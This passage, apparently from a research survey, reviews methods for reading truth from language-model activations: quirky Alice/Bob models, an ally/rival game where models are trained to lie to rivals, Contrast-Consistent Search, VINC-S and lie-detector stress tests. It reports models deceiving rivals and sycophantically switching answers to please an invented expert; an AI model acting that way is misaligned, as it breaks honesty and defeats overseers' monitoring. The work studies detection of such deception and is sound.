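Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes in later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's margin over chance was at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer that reached 0.88. Designers could apply this rule with only Alice's data, but part of the evidence for it came from how probes behaved on Bob's.

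In the same study, the researchers tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct ones. They collected probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged questions whose scores were far from this distribution. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95, without training on any examples of Bob's answers.

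These results are good evidence that a probe need not follow the model's output, but weak evidence about human simulators. Suppose a prompt with Bob's name gives 27 as the sum of 12 and 5. The model has learned to call this correct, but a person would call it wrong. A probe that tracked a competent person's judgment would therefore do as well on Bob's prompts as one that tracked the truth. Bob's prompts could separate those two probes only if his errors matched those of the people who supply the labels.

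Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered the possibility that a model might represent the views of some typical character in every context, then adjust its output to suit the character it is playing. Reading those views would help only if the typical character tends to be right. They also noted that a model might use one untruthful method throughout that happens to give correct answers wherever people can check. The experiments do not cover that case, because their models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

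### A secret bit for an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reduced the problem to a game about a single bit. The prompt states the bit, for example by setting an "access flag" to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

The model replies with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1. A probe therefore cannot succeed by detecting one particular letter. In this example, K stands for 1 and L for 0:

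| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained on these trials to predict the true bit could be reading either one, and perfect accuracy on further ally trials would not show which.

Let *t* be the true bit and *a* the prescribed answer. Since *a* = *t* on every ally trial, fitting a probe to predict *t* on those trials is the same calculation as fitting one to predict *a*. Both produce the same probe, which gives each trial, ally or rival, a score *s*.

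On rival trials, *a* = 1 − *t*. Pick a random rival trial *x* with a true bit of 1 and another, *y*, with a true bit of 0. Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC against the truth is

*P*(*s*(*x*) > *s*(*y*)) + ½ *P*(*s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*)).

For the prescribed answer, *y* is the positive case and *x* the negative one, so the AUROC is

*P*(*s*(*y*) > *s*(*x*)) + ½ *P*(*s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*)).

Either *x* scores higher, or *y* does, or they tie. These three probabilities add up to one, so the two AUROCs also add up to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for detecting the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting the prescribed answer.

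### The truth was still readable

A researcher who saw a truth probe score near zero on a deceptive model might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Jayabahu tested this by fitting a second probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label in both (mixed fitting). These are some of the AUROCs for the truth, measured at the final layer on rival trials that neither probe had trained on:

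| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
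| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the ally-fitted probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backward, but the mixed-fitted probe recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. The reversal happened late in the network. The ally-fitted probe still tracked the truth at layer 16 of 42 and began to fail at around layer 24. Mallen and colleagues found a similar difference between middle and later layers.

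The probes in the last two rows mostly followed the truth, so perfect aliasing allows a reversal but does not guarantee one. When answering rivals, the Llama model always said 1 and the Mistral model always said 0, whatever the bit was, so each was wrong about half the time by chance rather than through deception. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth on every rival trial, so the two AUROCs still summed to one.

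Jayabahu found no simple measure that predicted which probes would reverse. The results did not rise or fall consistently with either the rate of deception or the model's confidence. However, among the recorded models that told allies the truth at least 98 percent of the time and deceived rivals at least 99 percent, every ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or less at the final layer. It is also unclear whether the reversed probes were reading the prescribed answer or the answer the model actually gave, because the two are always the same in models that play the game perfectly.

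### Two probes that pass the same check

Another experiment produced the ambiguity without reward training. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, and fitted a probe on ally trials with one reference wording. Without refitting, this "frozen" probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials with the other 14 wordings. New probes fitted on ally trials for each of those 14 wordings scored between 0.080 and 1.000.

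For one wording, the frozen probe and the new one were both perfectly accurate on ally trials that neither had trained on. On the same rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. Much of the difference came from refitting the probe, so someone who saw only the new probes' scores might wrongly conclude that a change of wording had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

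A frozen probe can do worse than one fitted on the new setting. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the usual game to a version in which the model had to infer the bit, the score fell as low as 0.282. A probe fitted on the new version reached 1.000.

### Limits of the game

The game's main weakness is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers the bit may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. To address this, the prompt in the second version gives the number of items in two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q".

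In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not simply copying a word from the prompt. But this model deceived rivals only 54.5 percent of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3 percent. Three attempts to use rewards to train a reliable deceiver on inferred bits failed, so the most striking result in the table applies only to stated bits.

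Mixed fitting also used more data than ally fitting (700 trials versus about 350), and the two were not compared at equal size. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the extra trials, although extra ally trials would have left the labels just as ambiguous.

A model also does not necessarily use a bit that a probe can read. Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the direction that the mixed-fitted probe found, and this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

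True labels from deceptive contexts are the hardest requirement to meet when monitoring a real system, because developers who have not yet caught their model deceiving anyone may have none.

### The variety that helps

Ally and rival trials can serve as two environments. If the labels always record the true bit, then the true bit predicts them in the same way in both environments. The prescribed answer matches the labels on ally trials and contradicts them on rival trials, so requiring invariance would reject it. If the labels recorded the prescribed answer instead, requiring invariance would reject the true bit, just as human-judged labels in the vault favor the human simulator.

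Mixed fitting, which is ordinary logistic regression on the pooled trials, worked without an invariance penalty because the prescribed answer cannot fit true labels from both contexts. A penalty might help if the truth were harder to read than the prescribed answer, as with the noisy probe in the vault, but the bit in this game was perfectly readable.

Adding more ally trials with new wordings or topics would not separate the candidates, because the two labels would still be equal on every trial. Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of their questions on one model, Mistral 7B, using at least ten templates for each set. On Bob's hard questions, the plain probe then recovered 70 percent of the gap, up from 63 percent, while the probe that reads both answers recovered 83 percent, down from 87 percent.

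The game with inferred bits shows how specific the variety in training prompts has to be. In one test, the rule in every training prompt set the bit to 1 if the first quantity was larger. The labels were true, but a probe could match them by reading which quantity was larger and ignoring the rule. Probes at layers 16 and 20 scored 1.000 on further prompts with this rule and 0.000 when the rule was reversed. When the training prompts included both rules, a probe at layer 28 scored 0.984 on unseen question templates.

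Unlabeled rival trials could still be useful. The frozen and refitted probes that scored 0.986 and 0.080 gave the same answers on ally trials but ranked rival trials in nearly opposite orders. Running both on unlabeled rival trials would reveal the conflict, and a few true labels would show which probe to keep. DivDis uses the same reasoning, which works only if one of the candidate probes follows the truth.

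In the vault, ally trials correspond to scenes that people judge correctly, and rival trials to scenes that fool them. The designers could not calculate an AUROC from hidden thefts alone, because the true answer is "stolen" in all of them. They would also need scenes where a safe diamond looks stolen, which a thief has little reason to create.

### Truth against common misconceptions

Bob's errors come from an invented rule, and the rival's false answers come from the rules of a game. A human simulator instead makes the mistakes that people make. A closer test would check whether a probe follows the truth or a common misconception. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 do this, and those that do can use only misconceptions that someone has already corrected, since otherwise nobody could score the answers.

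Ordinary data also contains few cases that separate truth from popular belief. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked language models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers differed in only about 10 percent of cases. Some statements were aphorisms with no clear truth value, so not every difference separates truth from popular belief.

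TruthfulQA, a standard test from 2022, pairs correct answers with common misconceptions, but the two kinds of answer also differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. Without seeing the question, it identified correct answers with 68.9 percent accuracy. They then removed the pairs that most reinforced these clues, which left 476 of the original 790 and lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528.

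Other clues in TruthfulQA favor false answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that ranking answers by their similarity to the question scores 0.365, where 0.5 is chance, because the misconceptions tend to resemble the question more closely than the correct answers do. A truth probe could therefore do well or badly on the original test for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

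Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, varied belief while holding truth fixed. They compared falsehoods that people of a past era believed, such as that a medium called the luminiferous aether carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters from the past and measured its activations with a truth probe, using a scale on which 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

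The models took on their characters' identities in 98.4 percent of tests, but the falsehoods that the characters believed rose by only 0.05 on the scale. A second probe, which distinguished falsehoods that people of the era believed from those they rejected, had a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. This suggests that the model represents what people believed separately from what is true, as a truthful reporter needs to do.

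The evidence for this separation is not clear-cut. The believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 on the truth probe after training, but most of that score was present before training. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. A more intensive method, which trained the model on a written account of each character's worldview, raised the score of believed falsehoods by 0.124, so the separation may not hold under every kind of training.

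Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which some other feature stands out more than truth does. They tested methods that learn from easy questions and methods that use no labels. None performed reliably, and combining methods helped only partly.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of probes. The researchers had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. At first, the true answers came from a neutral assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character's prompt. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt.

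They also built tests for particular confusions. In one, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. In another, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Private false belief | Formatting instruction |
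|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the last row is the researchers' own. As in mixed fitting, its additional training examples have true labels in a context where the expected answer is false, here because the model is instructed to give a wrong answer. The probe also trained on one more topic than the probe in the row above, so these instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

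All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the formatting test. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on the test of private beliefs. Many of the earlier probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed the prompt.

Passing these tests does not rule out other confusions. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all the tests for particular confusions but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that probes also respond to other misleading features that nobody has identified.

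## Requiring the same answer under rewording and negation

The probe that passed von Klinski and colleagues' tests was trained on true labels in contexts where the expected answer was false. Some researchers have tried to do without such labels by relying on logic. A true statement stays true when reworded, and its negation is false, so a probe that tracks truth should give a statement and its paraphrase similar scores, and a statement and its negation opposite scores. These requirements rule out many features, but a feature that represents a person's beliefs meets them as well as one that represents the truth.

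### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an influential early method. CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both texts. One text in each pair is true, but the most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

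A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training uses no labels and minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, confidence, pushes the smaller probability toward zero. Here are the values for a few possible pairs:

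| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CCS answers the question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The second row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer.

Because of this symmetry, the loss does not determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested a way to identify the true group without labels, which is to join two statements from different groups with "and". One of the two must be false, so the combined statement is false, and the group the probe assigns it to is the false one.

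They tested CCS on ten datasets with language models of the time, such as T5 and GPT-J. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on true labels. When they prefixed each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This seemed to show that CCS could find knowledge that a model's output did not reflect, but a prefix of correct answers had similar effects, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

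Later tests made the results look less impressive. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger reported that untrained probes pointing in random directions averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation allowed each probe to swap its answers. CCS still did clearly better than the random probes, but its loss on new examples was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS and a later probe trained on labels both failed to generalize in very basic ways.

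### Adding paraphrases

In spring 2023, a team that included researchers at EleutherAI tried to make CCS more robust by adding paraphrases. They called the result VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It looks for a direction *w* in the model's activations, and a statement's score is how far its activations extend in that direction. Four terms determine which direction is best:

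- **Variance** rewards a direction that spreads different statements widely apart.
- **Paraphrase invariance** penalizes differences between the scores of statements that mean the same thing.
- **Negation consistency** rewards a direction in which a statement's score tends to be high when its negation's score is low.
- **Supervision** rewards a large gap between the average true statement and the average false one, where labels are available.

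The paraphrase term is a form of augmentation invariance in which rewording is the harmless alteration. A direction that gave every statement the same score would satisfy this term perfectly, so the other terms are needed.

The variance of the scores along *w* is *w*ᵀ*Cw*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations. The other terms have the same form with different matrices, so they can be combined into one problem:

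Maximize *w*ᵀ*Aw* over all *w* of length 1, where *A* = α*A*ᵥₐᵣ + β*A*ᵢₙᵥ + γ*A*ₙₑ + σ*A*ₛᵤₚ.

The subscripts stand for the four terms in the order above, and α, β, γ and σ are their weights. The solution is the leading eigenvector of *A*, the one with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or reverses, so *Aw* = λ*w*, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Since *A* is symmetric, its eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular, and every direction is a mixture of them. The value of *w*ᵀ*Aw* is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of each eigenvector is in the mixture, so no mixture can score higher than the leading eigenvector. For example, if the eigenvalues were 3, 1 and −2, an equal mixture would score 0.67, while the first eigenvector alone would score 3.

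This makes VINC-S easy to compute, and it can't get stuck at a poor solution, as CCS can. The direction's sign is still ambiguous because *w* and −*w* give the same objective value, so the team used labeled examples to decide which sign meant "true".

The same mathematics helps explain an oddity in the 2022 results. Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction where these differences vary most. It was 70.1 percent accurate, almost as good as CCS, although nothing in it mentions consistency. EleutherAI pointed to a standard identity:

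Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*).

The difference between a statement's score and its negation's score varies most when the two scores vary a lot and move in opposite directions. The simpler method therefore rewards negation consistency without an explicit term for it.

The team tested VINC-S on the quirky models, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. These are the average AUROCs over all layers, with a uniform template around the paraphrases:

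| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means (supervision term only) | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation consistency in equal parts, without paraphrases | 0.611 |

The gain over difference in means, which draws a line from the average false statement to the average true one, was less than 0.02. The best settings were all those that used variance and left out negation consistency, so it isn't clear that the paraphrase term produced the gain. Negation consistency, the idea CCS was built on, made the results worse. The test may have been somewhat unfair to all these methods, because they read activations after a proposed answer, a position the quirky models' training had not covered.

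EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" and judged that paraphrase invariance might be slightly useful, but still thought the idea was worth trying again. The method relies on a model giving the same credence to statements with the same meaning, which seems more likely with more capable models.

### Beliefs pass the same tests

A stronger model would not remove the main objection. Consider a hidden theft in the vault:

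| Statement | In fact | According to viewers |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | False | True |
| The pedestal has the diamond on it | False | True |
| The diamond is not on its pedestal | True | False |

Both columns keep their value when the statement is reworded and reverse it when the statement is negated. A probe that confidently reported either column would have a CCS loss of zero and give the same output for every paraphrase. Rewording changes neither the fact nor the belief, so no number of paraphrases can separate a direct translator from a human simulator.

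Rewording can still expose a probe that depends on a particular phrase or sentence length. People may also judge the same claim differently when its wording changes. A strict test might therefore reject a reporter that copied people's actual judgments, but it would accept one that worked out what a careful viewer would conclude from the footage.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that arbitrary features, not just beliefs, can minimize the CCS loss. For any way of sorting questions into two groups, let *h* be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a consistency term of [*h* − *h*]² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because one of its two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it gives "Yes"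 for exactly the questions in the first group.

A second theorem covers less confident probes. Starting from any probe, one can reverse its answers on any chosen set of questions without changing its loss, much as the first two rows of the CCS table have equal losses and opposite answers. (The proof uses a slightly corrected form of the confidence term.)

These theorems show that bad probes with a low loss exist, but not that such probes can be linear or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. Their prompts asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and two simpler clustering methods did no better than chance at judging the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted with perfect accuracy which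 word had been added.

To have a low loss, a probe that tracks the added word must respond to the combination of word and answer, since both texts in a pair end with the same word. For example, it can give a high score to "positive" before "Shed" and to "negative" before "Banana". The two texts in each pair then get opposite scores, and the final answer depends only on the added word. Subtracting the average "positive" and "negative" activations does not prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise points out that this step removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

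Real data is unlikely to have "Banana" added to it, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural addition. They described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, and added her opinion of each review, which they chose at random. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. A model trained to follow instructions was less affected, but gave similar results once Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

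A further experiment avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion on the final question. The model had to identify the topic of a text, after examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. These probes are closer to a human simulator, but the evidence is mixed. The simpler methods usually identified companies correctly, and so did CCS on the instruction-trained model. The prompt also ended with "Alice says", so a probe that gave Alice's answer may have been detecting what the model was about to output.

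The wording of the prompt affected the probes even without an added distraction. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths made the probes more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues argued that the instruction should have made no difference if the methods had found the model's knowledge.

Newer unsupervised methods have better results. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that their method was competitive with training on human labels, both on TruthfulQA and at checking mathematical answers. But people already know the answers to those questions. Canavan and colleagues also found that the unsupervised methods they tested were unreliable when another feature stood out more than truth.

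### How many truth-like features there are

Burns had expected CCS to find features other than the model's own view, including "what a human would say". He hoped that a model would consistently represent only a few such truth-like features, so that researchers could find them all and work out which was which. They could perhaps do the finding by repeating the search and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

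He suggested one way to do this for a model that knows more than people do. On a question too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50 percent, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. This could work for questions that people know they cannot answer, but it would fail for the hidden theft, where the viewers are confident and wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues doubted that only a few features would pass the consistency tests. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs could pass.

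The number of candidate probes could grow quickly with the number of facts. Suppose a model stores each of ten unrelated facts on its own axis, at +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can weight each axis by +1 or −1, and any choice of weights gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such probes, and only one gives the right answer about all ten facts. Burns thought that even about a thousand candidates might be manageable, but a hundred facts would give 2¹⁰⁰. Real networks are unlikely to store every fact separately, but they might store groups of claims this way, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects.

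The experimental evidence is ambiguous. Roger ran CCS 20 times on the same activations, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, and for one model the first probe scored 92 percent and the second 91. Roger concluded that there were many truth-like features and that picking out the model's beliefs might be hard. Burns replied that the probes might all be sorting statements in the same way, since two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space can be divided along many directions. Similar accuracy does not settle this. The experiment would have needed to test whether the probes disagree on questions where people are wrong, and it did not.

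### Searching for concepts by their shape

If negation and rewording leave too many candidates, researchers could add more requirements. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a small research team, set out a general framework in which researchers write down how a concept should relate to other concepts, then search the model for features that relate to one another in that way. Hänni compares it to Ramsification, a philosophical method for defining a theory's new terms. For example, if a theory says electrons have charge and cause lightning, one takes "electron" and "charge" to mean whatever makes the theory's statements as true as possible.

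CCS is a simple case, with negation as the only relation. Hänni proposed adding the other rules of logic, so that a feature that classifies "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also classify "Q" as true. The laws of probability also require, for example, that the probability of A equal the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B".

These would exclude many arbitrary features. A probe that accepted or rejected each statement at random would break the if-then rule about one time in eight. But consider the hidden theft again, with these three statements:

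- P: The camera has a clear view of the room.
- If P then Q: If the camera has a clear view of the room, the diamond is on its pedestal.
- Q: The diamond is on its pedestal.

The viewers can accept all three without contradiction. P and Q are in fact both false, and rejecting both is also consistent. Logic rules out only contradictory sets of beliefs, so it does not rule out the viewers' mistake.

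Hänni noted a similar difficulty in searching for a model's preferences. The rules that rational preferences obey also hold for rankings by the expected value of any quantity, so the search might return one of these rankings instead of the model's preferences. Ordinary language also poses a practical problem because it blurs distinctions that matter in logic, such as the one between "if P then Q" and "suppose P; then Q". The proposal described experiments that the team had not yet run.

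One argument for adding such requirements is that a capable model may represent the world more consistently than it represents what others believe, because errors in how it represents the world affect all its predictions. If so, the most consistent feature would be the one to trust. But this depends on how models divide their capacity between the two, which we cannot determine by logic alone.

### Harmful statements and their opposites

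*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) adapts CCS to measure how consistently a CCS probe treats opposite statements, not to make the probe more accurate. The method, PA-CCS, pairs safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Feminists advocate equality" and a hostile claim that they do not. Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement in a pair gives four texts, and the probe assigns each a probability.

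One measure, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = *p*(safe, Yes) · *p*(harmful, Yes) + *p*(safe, No) · *p*(harmful, No).

The other, polar consistency, compares answers that should match, such as "Yes" to the safe statement and "No" to the harmful one. It is close to zero when they match and negative when the probe's preference between the statements reverses with the added word.

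The researchers applied both measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. To check whether the probes were responding to meaning, they replaced the word "not" with the nonsense token "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Using a different kind of opposite statement changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were therefore sensitive to negation itself, at least in the layers that separated safe from harmful statements well enough to be included.

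Neither measure depends much on which side the model takes. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate this with invented probabilities:

| | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

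Both sets of answers are consistent, so telling them apart requires a label that marks which statement is safe. Even with that label, a probe that tracks what most people find acceptable could do as well as one that tracks what the model represents as true.

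## Whether truth probes hold across subjects and kinds of falsehood

Contrast-Consistent Search assumes that a model represents truth in the same way whatever a statement is about. Invariance training depends on a similar assumption, since it can find a stable feature only if the model contains one. Researchers test this by training a truth probe on one kind of statement and applying it to another. The probes often fail, either because the model has no general truth feature or because the training data did not distinguish that feature from others. One linear probe can work across many kinds of falsehood, but so far this has usually required training data that includes them.

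### Seven tasks with different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued against a general truth feature in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a separate linear probe on each dataset to predict the mark from the answering model's activations.

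Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but in most other transfers, the probe did much worse than one trained on the target dataset. To find out why, the researchers compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, while one pair that transferred well had a similarity above 0.7.

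A probe trained on six of the datasets together did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Weighted sums of the six separate directions also did worse, as did a more complex probe made of 16 small networks.

Azizian and colleagues concluded that models probably have several incompatible geometries of truth. But their probes predicted whether the model's own answers were right, and a model may answer wrongly because it never learned the right answer. The equivalent in the vault would be a predictor that no longer represents where the diamond is. The probes may also have been detecting the model's uncertainty, which could look different in arithmetic and biology even if the model represented the facts it had learned in the same way in both.

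### Negation and depth

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used statements already known to be true or false. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-trained version of the 70B model.

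Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while making many mistakes. A separate check showed that the probes were not creating the distinction between true and false statements themselves. On one topic, they scored 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 when its weights were randomized.

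Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about which country a city is in, then tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements also worked on the negated ones.

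Two features could produce this pattern. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In these sentences, the product τ*p* records whether the city and the country belong together:

| Statement | τ | *p* | τ*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
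| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

On affirmative statements, τ and τ*p* are always equal, so a probe trained only on those could follow either one. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation, and one that does not reverse explained about 10 percent. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that does not reverse dominated.

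Poulis and colleagues also found that probes failed in later layers when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that required counting among five, while a probe trained on the harder statements scored 0.82. A probe trained on simple facts preceded by "Is the following correct?" was almost perpendicular to one trained without the question. Designers would therefore also need to vary the wording around a statement.

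### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides of this dispute can be right. They propose that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that do so in several domains, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain may find a mixture of these, so a general direction could still exist even if the probe fails in other domains.

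Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

Two more datasets concern lying. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from an invented expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest example in which the same expert favors the model's original answer to the same question.

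In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labeled the false statements honest and the true ones lies.

Probes trained on any one of the five truth types worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each one, about as well as the best specialized probes.

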